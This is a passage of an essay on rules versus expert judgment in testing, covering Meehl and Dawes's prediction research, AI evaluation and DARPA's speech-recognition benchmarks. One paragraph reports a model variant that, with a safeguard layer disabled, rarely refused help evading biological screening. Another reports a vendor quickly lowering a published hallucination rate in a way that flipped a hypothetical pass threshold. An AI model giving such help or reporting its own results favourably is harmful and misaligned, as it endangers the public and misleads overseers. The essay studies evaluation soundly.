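In 1877 the German physiologist Rudolf Virchow told a meeting of scientists that he had spent thirty years trying to rid himself of subjectivity and had not entirely succeeded. He was struggling against his own opinions and theories, whereas in Porter's account the pressure comes from outsiders, such as the railroads and utilities that opposed the Corps of Engineers.

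Both kinds of pressure were present in the early history of X-rays. Daston and Galison observe that doctors worried about deception by others, while researchers worried about deceiving themselves. Around 1900, American surgeons feared that patients would use X-ray photographs against them in malpractice suits. A small change in the tube's position could distort the picture, but some judges and juries were ready to treat it as infallible. The American Surgical Association advised its members to learn to read the photographs. Porter's theory explains this response well, because the surgeons were experts under threat who tried to keep control of the interpretation.

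The two pressures are not always easy to separate, because a scientist might sincerely practise self-restraint and still benefit from being seen to do so. According to Daston and Galison, displays of self-denial also persuaded others that scientists deserved an authority once held by priests.

The two accounts nevertheless lead to different predictions about a testing regime. Suppose the pharmacy regulator's marking model fails a safe reply because it uses the word "GP" where the grading scale has "doctor". On either account, the staff might refuse to change that one mark even after a pharmacist notices the mistake. Porter would attribute the refusal to fear that a rival manufacturer will accuse them of favouritism, while Daston and Galison would attribute it to the staff's fear that they would notice such mistakes more often in products they liked.

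An internal trial that no manufacturer will see would help tell the two motives apart. Staff who only feared complaints would correct the mark, while staff who distrusted themselves would leave it and record the error. If Porter's version is right, rules will also loosen once critics lose interest or power, and testers will say little about faults nobody else has found. If self-restraint is the cause, strictness should depend more on how the testers were trained, and they should publish the faults themselves, as Christeller did. They might also turn to expert readers without outside pressure if the scores proved too hard to interpret, a problem relevant to some AI companies' use of expert judgment.

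Self-restraint resembles the accuracy account in motive, because the tester wants to avoid bias, but it can lead people to keep a procedure that measures the wrong thing. In *The Myth of Objective Data*, Feinberg describes a conscientious student who had to design a way of recording information about socks. She included only what she could measure, such as thickness and the circumference of the ankle opening, and left out how the sock would feel. Feinberg considers the ankle measurement useless and the decision to include it thoroughly subjective. Outside distrust does not explain the student's choice well, since the teacher grading her work wanted students to use their judgment.

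### Algorithms in newsrooms and courts

In *From daguerreotypes to algorithms*, the sociologist Angèle Christin (2016) applies the three ideals to computer programs. She argues that disputes over whether machines are more objective than experts are easier to understand in light of this longer history. For example, a company that advertises a program as free of a judge's prejudices is making much the same promise that scientists once made about photographs.

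Her fieldwork suggests that organisations may make this promise without relying on it much. Stanford News (2017) reports that she observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York and was also studying four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France. Managers often described their organisations as "data-driven", but workers in both fields had found ways to minimise the effect of algorithms on their daily work. On Porter's account, we would expect this gap if the algorithms were there largely for outsiders. The gap doesn't show whether workers made better decisions by resisting the algorithms.

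Galison uses the word "algorist" for someone who deeply distrusts human judgment and thinks it violates objectivity. One of his examples is Anne Milgram, a former attorney general of New Jersey, who compared judges to baseball scouts relying on instinct. Her team examined more than 900 risk factors and selected nine to predict whether a defendant would commit a new crime, commit a violent act or fail to return to court. But Milgram wanted judges to combine these predictions with their own judgment, so she is less extreme than Galison's definition suggests.

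Galison warns that mechanical objectivity is one scientific virtue among several and can conflict with the others. After the Second World War, Kodak and Ilford made a film that recorded the tracks of subatomic particles, but they kept its composition secret, so physicists could never be completely confident that they understood what they were seeing. A defendant has a similar problem when a secret program influences a sentence. The program may reduce the judge's discretion, but the defence cannot examine the choices of the people who wrote it.

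His history is good evidence that a more mechanical method is not always more scientific. It is weaker evidence for preferring human judgment today, because his examples of experts beating rules come mostly from the mid-twentieth century. Computers now do much of the particle-track sorting that he says once required trained people. Whether a formula predicts reoffending better than a judge is a separate question, which requires comparing their predictions on the same cases.

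## Clinical prediction: evidence that rules can beat experts

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about twenty studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Each study used the same cases to compare human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at predicting an outcome that researchers could check later, such as success at university, relapse or violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the psychologists had. This research, and the much larger body of work that followed it, is the best evidence for the accuracy account.

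Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, define clinical and mechanical prediction by how each combines information. In clinical prediction, a person thinks the case over, perhaps with colleagues, while mechanical prediction uses a fixed procedure such as an equation. A formula can therefore use human impressions, such as a psychiatrist's rating of how anxious a patient seems.

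Meehl thought clinicians predicted less accurately than rules partly because they ignored base rates, meaning how common an outcome is among people in general. Another cause is inconsistency, since experts who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions.

### An inspector and her own formula

Suppose that, before the scored test came in, one of the pharmacy regulator's inspectors spent an afternoon with each chatbot, counted its wrong doses and missing warnings, and predicted how many of its next 100 replies to customers would be unsafe. An analyst finds that, on average, her predictions equal the sum of the two counts, but they are higher when she is tired and lower when the previous product was terrible. The analyst writes down the sum as a formula, and the regulator later checks both the inspector's predictions and the formula's.

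| Chatbot | Formula (wrong doses + missing warnings) | Inspector's prediction | Unsafe replies found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 3 = 5 | 9 | 6 |
| B | 4 + 4 = 8 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 6 + 3 = 9 | 5 | 11 |
| D | 5 + 7 = 12 | 15 | 10 |
| E | 8 + 6 = 14 | 11 | 15 |
| F | 3 + 7 = 10 | 12 | 13 |

The formula's predictions are off by 1.7 replies on average, and the inspector's by 3.3. She is no harsher than the formula overall, because her predictions add up to the same total. If she could ban one product, she would ban D, although E is the worst. The formula contains nothing she didn't know, and it is more accurate only because her departures from it were random. If she had departed from it because she noticed that a chatbot misunderstood slang, her predictions might have been more accurate than the formula's.

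In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality-test profiles to judge whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each part of the test and turned those weights into a formula. For 26 of the 29 clinicians, the formula was more accurate than the clinician whose weights it used.

### Formulas with the wrong weights

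In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that a linear model can do well even if nobody has worked out the best weights. Such a model multiplies each predictor by a weight and adds up the results. A "proper" model uses weights fitted to past outcomes, while an "improper" one uses weights chosen some other way, most simply by making them all equal.

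The predictors must be on a common scale before they are added. Dawes compares a graduate school applicant who has an admissions test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with another who has 680 and 3.7. If the average applicant has 650 and 3.5, and the standard deviation (the usual spread around the average) is 50 points on the test and 0.2 in grades, the first applicant is 2 standard deviations above average on the test and 1 below in grades, for a total of +1. The second is 0.6 above on the test and 1 above in grades, for a total of +1.6, and ranks higher.

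At the University of Oregon, Dawes tried to predict how the psychology faculty would rate 111 graduate students a few years after admission. A formula that gave equal weight to test score, grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's ratings (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Dawes and Bernard Corrigan also tried random weights, choosing only whether each weight was positive or negative.

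| What the judges or formulas predicted | Average judge | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of shapes in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

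Random weights did about as well as the experts' own weights, so the formulas in Goldberg's study probably didn't beat the clinicians by capturing their special wisdom. Almost any consistent weights in the right direction will work, because moderate changes to them hardly alter the ranking. Weights fitted to past outcomes still did better for the psychiatric diagnoses, where there were many patients. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor before they beat equal ones.

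The expert's remaining job is to choose the predictors, which Dawes thinks people do well. He says the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors examined tissue samples, recorded particular features and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features the same doctors had recorded did.

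The Oregon comparison is weaker than it looks, so the case against the experts depends on the other studies. The committee's figure of 0.19 is based on only 23 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year. The committee had also admitted all the students, and a judge's ratings tend to correlate less with later success when the people rated lowest are excluded.

### How often each method won

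In 2000, Grove and four colleagues published *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis that statistically summarises 136 studies of human health and behaviour. In each study, people and a mechanical procedure predicted the same kind of outcome. The researchers converted the results to a common scale of accuracy and counted one method as more accurate only if the gap was large enough.

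Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate than the experts on average. It was clearly more accurate in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts were clearly more accurate in 6 to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Neither experience nor the type of judge made much difference, and the experts did relatively worse when they had interview material.

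Later meta-analyses also found that statistical methods predicted better than experts. In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 56 years of research on mental health practitioners and found statistical methods 13% more accurate in the most rigorous studies. In 2013, Kuncel and colleagues reviewed research on hiring and university admissions and found that combining information by formula rather than by judgment improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50%.

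The many ties make the usual claim that formulas beat experts a little too strong, but a formula seldom does much worse. That may be reason enough for an organisation to use one, since a formula costs very little per case. But if the two are equally accurate, cost or public acceptance can decide the matter, and accuracy alone no longer explains the choice.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of when an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but somebody then learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would discard the prediction. The equation leaves out broken legs only because they are too rare to appear in the data used to build it.

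In the broken-leg example, nobody disputes that the leg is broken, and everyone knows that a broken leg tends to keep people at home. A parole officer who sees "something in his eyes" has neither an undisputed fact nor a known effect to rely on. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued in 1989 that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and on the whole do worse than if they had followed it. An organisation can test this for itself by recording each override with its reason and later comparing the outcomes with the formula's original predictions.

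### Objections from the experts' side

Dawes points out that only 5 of Goldberg's 29 clinicians did better than equal weights, and none did better than the fitted formula. He is replying to some critics who thought researchers had picked mediocre experts. In another study, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. Only 9 beat a single ratio, assets divided by liabilities, which was right 80% of the time.

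A university dean complained to Dawes that the formulas were hardly any good either, since their correlation was about 0.4 and the committee's was 0.2. "Twice nothing is nothing," the dean said. Squaring those correlations shows that the committee accounted for 4% of the variation and the formulas for 16%. Dawes answered that the other 84% may be luck, which no expert could predict either.

Dawes's reply about long-term outcomes is less convincing. Most of the studies predicted something quick and easy to record, such as first-year grades, because researchers would have had to wait decades for long-term results. Dawes says that critics had 25 years to find a case where experts predicted the long-term outcome better, and never did. But if such studies are nearly impossible to run, their absence is weak evidence. He also recommends equal weights for predicting outcomes that nobody can measure,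 such as a student's eventual fulfilment in the profession. That may be good advice, but the evidence doesn't cover such outcomes.

An expert who predicts less accurately than a formula can still have some skill. According to *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients* (2008), most people in the field believed in the late 1970s that psychiatrists and psychologists could not predict which patients would become violent, but by 2008 the field considered that belief false.

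### More accurate and still unpopular

Hospitals and admissions offices did not widely adopt scores despite Meehl's and Dawes's results, which suggests that better prediction is not why organisations adopt them. In 1979 Dawes knew of four American universities that used a linear model to select applicants, and all four went back to personal judgment for the final choice. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried Goldberg's formula for psychiatric diagnosis and dropped it because it made obvious errors, although no one had found a clinician who made fewer.

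Dawes also describes a committee that did adopt a formula. In 1970 he suggested that Oregon's fellowship committee use a points system to divide fellowship cuts among departments, and was told that nobody could systematise human judgment. Six months later the committee adopted such a system, having realised that making the cuts by intuition was politically and ethically impossible. This is much closer to Porter's thesis about distrust than to the idea that institutions adopt rules for their accuracy. The evidence that rules predict better is strong, but it does little to explain why a committee adopts one.

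### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had long studied firefighters and others whose intuition works. They mostly agreed. They accept that intuition is the recognition of familiar patterns, and that it can be skilled only if the environment contains reliable cues and the person has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them.

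An experienced fire commander can often sense that a building is about to collapse, because buildings give early signs and commanders see many fires. Nurses in a neonatal unit recognised dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers have less chance to develop this kind of intuition, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed it. The political experts Philip Tetlock studied were no better at long-term forecasts than newspaper readers.

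People can learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would soon develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so he was giving them the disease.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions for expertise hold. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he knew how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he remained just as confident in them. A person can also be skilled at one part of a job and not another, as with auditors who are good at checking accounts but poor at spotting fraud. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus since the 1990s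 that expertise exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

To show that a rule predicts better than an expert, researchers need many similar cases, outcomes they can observe, and a relation between predictor and outcome that holds for new cases. Experts need much the same conditions to learn from experience. Where these conditions are missing, the studies by Meehl and his successors support neither the rule nor the expert.

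### AI tests that meet the conditions

Some AI failures are frequent and easy to observe. A chatbot answers millions of questions, and checkers can measure how often it states something false as fact, an error developers call hallucination. A regulator could compare a test's predictions with the error rate in real use, as the pharmacy regulator did with its 500 conversations, and learn from the difference.

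Frequent failures are also easier to repair. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with one layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused them all. Scored testing revealed the fault within days, and an expert's general impression would probably have been a less reliable way to find it.

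The reported rate of a failure can change even when the failure is easy to count. OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, and changed it to 2% within about three hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). The company said that, after its fixes, the numbers were its best estimate of how the model released to users would perform. The rate for the previous model also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%, so Astra still ranked ahead of it. With a limit of 3%, however, Astra would have gone from failing to passing.

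### Rare disasters and short-lived models

Tests are much less informative about very rare failures. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, testers still can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day in a product with a million daily conversations. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, all resembling real use. In a note added six days after it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, OpenAI accepts that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

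A catastrophe that has never happened is even harder to predict with a formula, because there are no outcomes to fit the formula to. An expert may notice an unusual fact that a formula would miss, such as a new ability that makes an old safety test irrelevant, but has had no practice at forecasting AI catastrophes and has never learned which past warnings were right.

Models also change faster than anyone can collect outcomes. The system card for GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed less than eleven weeks later. Data on how the first model behaved in use may help predict how the second will behave, but only if the same test score predicts the same behavior in both. Oregon's psychologists could assume with much more confidence that a score would predict the same outcome for next year's applicants as for earlier ones.

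### Judging research proposals without outcomes

Researchers who want AI systems to help with safety research face this difficulty, because much of that research concerns risks from systems that don't exist yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark in which the task is to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. All three work at the AI company Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. An Anthropic model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

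Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another's preferences 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which a researcher with that level of confidence gave the two proposals scores at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

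The best AI model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40 and 60%, so even the best result is only slightly better than chance. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general benchmarks for agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own).

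The 77% figure measures agreement between researchers, which is a kind of reliability, rather than accuracy. Each label is one researcher's preference, and nobody carried out the proposed studies to see which taught more. Selecting clear-cut pairs also raised the figure, so it provides little evidence about the close decisions that a funder finds difficult. If the ten researchers share a mistaken belief about which techniques will work, a model would score better by copying that belief than by judging correctly. The models' low scores may well reflect bad judgment, but the labels can't rule out that the models were right where the researchers were wrong.

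Baig and colleagues analysed the recorded discussions and found that 17% of disagreements came from somebody misreading the proposal, which discussion can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, which only experiments can settle. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Dawes would have had them score each of these separately and add the scores.

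A LessWrong user who read *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. The published schedule gives the same figure. More reading time might raise agreement considerably, but it still wouldn't provide an outcome to check the researchers' judgments against.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests a related skill. The model designs a series of experiments on a fixed research problem, a separate program runs them, and the score depends on how well the work turns out. On eight tasks, the best of 20 models reached the same score as the best human attempts with less than half the computing power, though the margin of error extends from slightly less computing power to less than a quarter as much. The claim that a machine outperformed experts therefore rests on outcomes, as it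 did in Meehl's comparisons. But *TasteVal* gives every participant the research problem, so it does not test the choice of what to study, which is a large part of what the TASTE researchers were judging.

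## DARPA's speech recognition tests: scores that restored funding

Scored tests became routine in AI research after American sponsors lost trust in the researchers they funded. The change began in speech recognition, the conversion of spoken words into text, where the main sponsor was DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The linguist Mark Liberman has described this history in several articles and talks, and most later accounts rely on his.

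### Pierce's attack

In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government on machine translation, published a discouraging report. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, chaired the committee. It said it could not judge how much the government should spend, but wanted the money to go "hardheadedly toward important, realistic, and relatively short-range goals".

Three years later Pierce attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal, this time writing alone. He compared people in the field to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" who attracted money with glamour and deceit. He wrote that a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and that nobody gained any clear knowledge from it. In the abstract, which IEEE (2021) reproduced in slides on the field's history, he suggested that researchers ask why they were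 working on the problem. He also argued that listeners supply much of what they hear from memory, so a machine that could type whatever anyone said would need a native speaker's knowledge of the language.

Pierce complained that researchers had deceived their sponsors and had learned very little. Regular scores can do a lot to prevent deception, because a sponsor can see whether a system works. They do less to ensure that researchers learn anything, since a laboratory can raise its score without understanding why.

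Liberman blames Pierce's two attacks for a funding winter from 1975 to 1986, when he says there was no US research money for machine translation or speech recognition. But DARPA paid for speech research from 1971 to 1975, after Pierce's letter, and was frustrated with the results, so its distrust probably came as much from its own experience as from Pierce.

Researchers had also damaged their own credibility. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) describes a "pyramid system" in which researchers declared their problems solved at the end of each grant and proposed something more ambitious for the next. Before Kenneth Church published a 1988 paper on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, people told him that this and every other problem in syntax had already been solved.

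### Wayne, Sears and Pallett

Liberman credits the restart to Charles Wayne, a DARPA program manager. Wayne proposed giving every laboratory the same well-defined task and having a neutral agency measure the results on shared data. Church and Hestness agree, and add that no other sort of program could have won funding in America at the time. *Datasets*, a chapter of a machine learning textbook, gives the same account, but it cites Liberman and Church. Church also belonged to the research community that benefited, so the agreement between these accounts is weaker confirmation than it looks.

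Documents from the time suggest that the work began earlier and involved more people than Liberman describes. *Speech Recognition* (Baumann, 1986), the proceedings of a DARPA workshop held that February, names Commander Allen Sears as the program manager. More than 45 people attended, including researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, MIT and the contractor BBN. Sears announced that David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards (later NIST, which now also evaluates AI systems) would manage performance evaluation and data collection. The DARPA procedures followed a model for testing speech recognisers that Pallett had published in 1985. Liberman's account therefore seems right about the method and nearly right about the date, but Wayne shared the work with Sears and Pallett, who were already planning evaluations early in 1986.

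### Shared recordings and withheld tests

Liberman calls the method the common task framework. Laboratories agree on a task and develop their systems on shared training data. They then run the systems on test data they have not used before, and a program computes the score.

For DARPA's first task, BBN composed sentences about naval matters from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them. The organisers set aside roughly half the recordings for training and the rest for tests. In the last week of February 1987, the Bureau sent test recordings to BBN and Carnegie Mellon. According to *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987), each laboratory had to process 100 sentences and report on all of them, so it could not leave out those its system recognised poorly.

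The laboratories ran the tests themselves, and this remained the usual arrangement. *Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST* (2001) describes the agency preparing test sets for developers, who run the tests and send back the results. The Bureau was neutral mainly in that it chose the data and set the rules, but the laboratories influenced both. BBN's preference for speakers who had finished recording all their training sentences strongly affected the choice of four speakers for its test.

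The separation between training and test data was also imperfect. Both laboratories had the full list of written sentences, including those in the test. Some of their grammars, which limit the words that can follow one another, were adapted to that list. Pallett disclosed this and warned that repeated experiments on test material amount to training on it. In 1988 the organisers held back another set of recordings for future rounds.

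In the first round, each laboratory used its own scoring program. The Bureau then wrote a standard program, with features taken from the software of four research sites, and distributed it for the October tests. The speech laboratories had a common method within months, while the agencies that built dams had tried for years without agreeing on one.

### Word error rate

The main score was the word error rate. A program lines up the recogniser's output with a correct transcript, called the reference, and counts substitutions (S), where one word replaces another, deletions (D), where a word is missing, and insertions (I), where there is an extra word. If the reference has N words, then

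word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose a pharmacist says "do not take the tablets with cold milk" and the recogniser prints "do not take tablets with a gold milk". It has deleted "the", inserted "a" and substituted "gold" for "cold". That is three errors against the eight words spoken, so the word error rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. Three other transcripts of the same sentence would score as follows.

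| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| do not take tablets with cold milk | 1 deletion | 12.5% |
| do take the tablets with cold milk | 1 deletion | 12.5% |
| don't take the tablets with cold milk | 1 substitution, 1 deletion | 25% |

Leaving out "not" reverses the instruction, but it raises the error rate no more than leaving out "the". The transcript with "don't" keeps the pharmacist's exact meaning but has the highest error rate of the three, because the rules in Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (1988) count a contraction as two errors.

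The error rate can exceed 100%, since a recogniser may insert any number of extra words. Pallett's figures typical of the best results in October 1987 add up to 6.5%. The figures for a poor result, obtained without a grammar to narrow the choice of words, add up to about 154%.

Automatic scoring still relied on rules that people had to choose. "San Diego" counted as one word and "Bering Strait" as two. "Max" for "maximum" counted as an error, although Pallett recognised that the meaning was acceptable. In June 1988 the organisers began to accept homophones, such as "their" for "there", when a system ran without a grammar, because it could not tell them apart by sound. This change alone would slightly improve the scores.

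The program also searches for the alignment with the lowest penalty, which makes bad systems look better than they are, because some wrong words line up with right ones by chance. Melvyn Hunt simulated a very poor recogniser with a true error rate of about 181%, and the alignment method measured about 154%. The bias was tiny for good systems. Marking the start and end of every word by hand would have reduced it, but the organisers decided the extra precision wasn't worth the cost.

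For the October 1987 test, the organisers reused 40 sentences on which BBN's system had made errors in March, so that improvement would be easier to demonstrate. A system tends to do better when retested on sentences it previously got wrong, even if it has not improved overall. Nobody completed the comparison with the March results, and Pallett warned that the difficult sentences would bias the overall results downwards.

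Pallett was open about other faults too. He had taken blocks of consecutive sentences from the recording sessions, although people tend to read more carefully at the beginning, and he took personal responsibility for not randomising the selection. His openness resembles Christeller's decision to leave the torn edges of tissue in his atlas, and suggests that the testers cared about accuracy as well as satisfying DARPA.

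### What users do with a transcript

In *Automatic language and information processing*, Karen Sparck Jones (2001) accepted that word error rate was a suitable measure of transcription. But she argued that, apart from dictation, people seldom want a transcript for its own sake. They want to find a recording or ask about a flight, and DARPA's tests assumed that better transcription would make a system better at such tasks.

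Her example of searching recordings shows how this assumption can fail. A search index normally ignores word order and discards small words such as "the", so errors in either don't affect it. She thought it better to count errors only in the terms the index uses. Once the transcripts are fairly good, the search method affects the results far more than the recogniser does, and a user who doubts a transcript can listen to the recording. McCowan, Moore and colleagues (2005), in *On the Use of Information Retrieval Measures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, likewise drew on document search to evaluate speech systems meant for practical use.

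In a spoken enquiry, the machine can ask about what it missed. Sparck Jones gives an example in which it recognizes only part of the first request and asks a follow-up question. It then has all the information it needs after the same number of turns as a machine that recognized everything, though their word error rates would be very different.

Sparck Jones wanted to keep common tests with many teams and extend them to cover the people using the systems. DARPA's first tests had included a small step in that direction in March 1987, when three visitors each read 30 sentences aloud to the machines at BBN and Carnegie Mellon. Error rates were similar to those for the recorded speakers but higher than those for some of the highly experienced speakers whom laboratories used in demonstrations, a difference that would matter to a sponsor worried about glamour and deceit. The visitors were reading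 prepared sentences in quiet rooms, so the check was still far from ordinary use. It also took considerable effort, and the organisers dropped it in June 1988.

The problem continued after those early tests. Church and Hestness report that Jack Godfrey observed a large gap between systems' results on standard academic tests and their performance on the tasks sponsors cared about. They reject the excuse that a sponsor's results may vary, and think the tests should address the gap.

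### Resistance and renewed money

Many speech researchers disliked the tests at first. Liberman recalls complaints that it was like being in "first grade again". Engineers who shared Pierce's view objected for a different reason. They thought speech recognition was as hopeless as turning water into gasoline, and that no measurement would change that.

Scored tests kept researchers from winning money with an impressive demonstration alone, and they let funders follow progress from year to year. Government programs often end after about five years, but funding for speech and language research continued almost without a break for three decades. Program managers also had to find agencies that wanted the research, and graphs of falling error rates helped persuade those agencies.

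Researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour, and some groups joined the tests without DARPA money. The accuracy account predicts this kind of private use. But *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) quotes Liberman, who compared the cycle of training and testing to an addictive "gambling game". Researchers may return to a test because it gives fast, clear feedback, even if it measures the wrong thing.

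### Whether the tests improved speech recognition

Liberman reports that error rates on a typical task fell by a fixed percentage each year until they approached a floor that depended on the task and the quality of the data. A fall of 10% a year, for example, halves the error rate in about six and a half years. Most of the progress came from many small improvements. As systems improved, organisers moved to harder material, from read sentences to telephone conversations, so falling error rates on a single task are better evidence of progress than comparisons across tasks.

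The shared tests also made it easier to compare rival methods. In February 1986 a group at Carnegie Mellon was still making pictures of speech sounds, sorting them into piles by eye, and writing rules to tell the sounds apart. Like the Gibbses' readers of brain waves, these researchers relied on trained judgment. By April 1988 the university was reporting benchmark results for SPHINX, which used hidden Markov models. This statistical method learns from recordings how likely a word is to produce particular sounds. Sparck Jones credits the competitive tests with helping the field converge on that method and improve it substantially.

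Faster computers account for some of the progress, as she also notes, and nobody ran a comparable program without tests, so it is hard to say how much the tests sped it up. But the systems did get better at transcribing speech they had not processed before, and large companies later built products on the technology. Researchers used the scores to guide many small improvements, so the scores were almost certainly useful for more than reassuring sponsors.

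The scores were less reliable for comparing machines with people. By 2019, the error rates several companies had reported on a collection of telephone conversations were within the range of disagreement between human transcribers. Church and Hestness would not conclude that the machines were as good as people, because two careful listeners may reasonably disagree about a mumbled word, while computers make mistakes no person would.

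### Strong sponsors and weak researchers

Campolo applies Porter's argument to the speech researchers. In Campolo's account, they were weak, Pierce had high scientific status when he attacked them, and they accepted outside measurement much as the Army engineers had accepted cost-benefit analysis. The sequence of events fits. The researchers had lost their funding before they accepted the tests, so there is a sign of their weakness apart from the acceptance itself.

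Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that DARPA had "both the authority and the resources" to make the common task framework the new norm. Porter's thesis can allow for strong sponsors, as it can for the party officials in Stalinist Hungary, but an explanation based on distrust alone leaves out their power. Railroads and utilities distrusted the Corps of Engineers but could not dictate a method to it, whereas DARPA paid the speech laboratories and could make a common test a condition of the work.

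Freiesleben and Zezulka note that Bill Highleyman set out many of the same principles in a 1959 doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters, and sent his data to other researchers by post. His method did not become the norm for another three decades. This delay suggests that a good way to measure needed a powerful sponsor before most of the field would adopt it.

Document search fits Porter's account less well. According to Church and Hestness, researchers in that field had used shared tests since the 1960s. The field was so small that at one time almost everyone at its main conference had studied under Gerard Salton or Sparck Jones, or under one of their students. On Porter's account, such a close group should have been able to rely on personal judgment, as the high-energy physicists did. But it trusted numbers more than personalities, perhaps because relevant documents were fairly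 easy to count. In computational linguistics, where researchers belonged to hostile schools and reviewers favoured papers from their own, evaluation came later, after the field lost funding.

### From a score to a wider claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka ask what has to be true before a benchmark score supports a claim about anything beyond the benchmark. They write the argument as

M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the conclusion that somebody wants to draw. The measurements support the conclusion only together with the assumptions. They recommend four steps: state the conclusion precisely, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against them, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

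The most modest conclusion to draw from a test score is that the system will make errors at about the same rate on further examples of the same kind. This conclusion requires the test data to be independent of the system, sampled fairly from one unchanging source, and large enough. DARPA's first tests had problems with all three requirements. Some grammars drew on the test sentences, the recordings came in consecutive blocks, and 100 test sentences contained only about 830 words, from as few as four speakers.

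Concluding that speech recognition in general has improved also requires content validity, meaning that the test represents the ability in question, and external validity, meaning that other reasonable tests would give similar results. TIMIT, another collection of recordings that DARPA funded, shows how a test can fall short. It has 630 speakers, mainly employees of Texas Instruments. About 70% were men and 92% were white, and its makers left a small number of people with foreign accents off the published disc. A low error rate on TIMIT is therefore reasonable evidence only about similar speakers. According to *Datasets*, commercial recognisers still performed unequally across racial groups decades later.

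A sponsor choosing a system for actual use must also assume what Freiesleben and Zezulka call consequential validity, meaning that the scores reflect the consequences of the decisions people will make with them. In their weather forecasting example, the model with the lowest average error is the right choice for a government only if its errors are also the least harmful. Sparck Jones's examples give reason to doubt this assumption in speech recognition, since an error in an important word can ruin a search while ten errors in small words have no effect.

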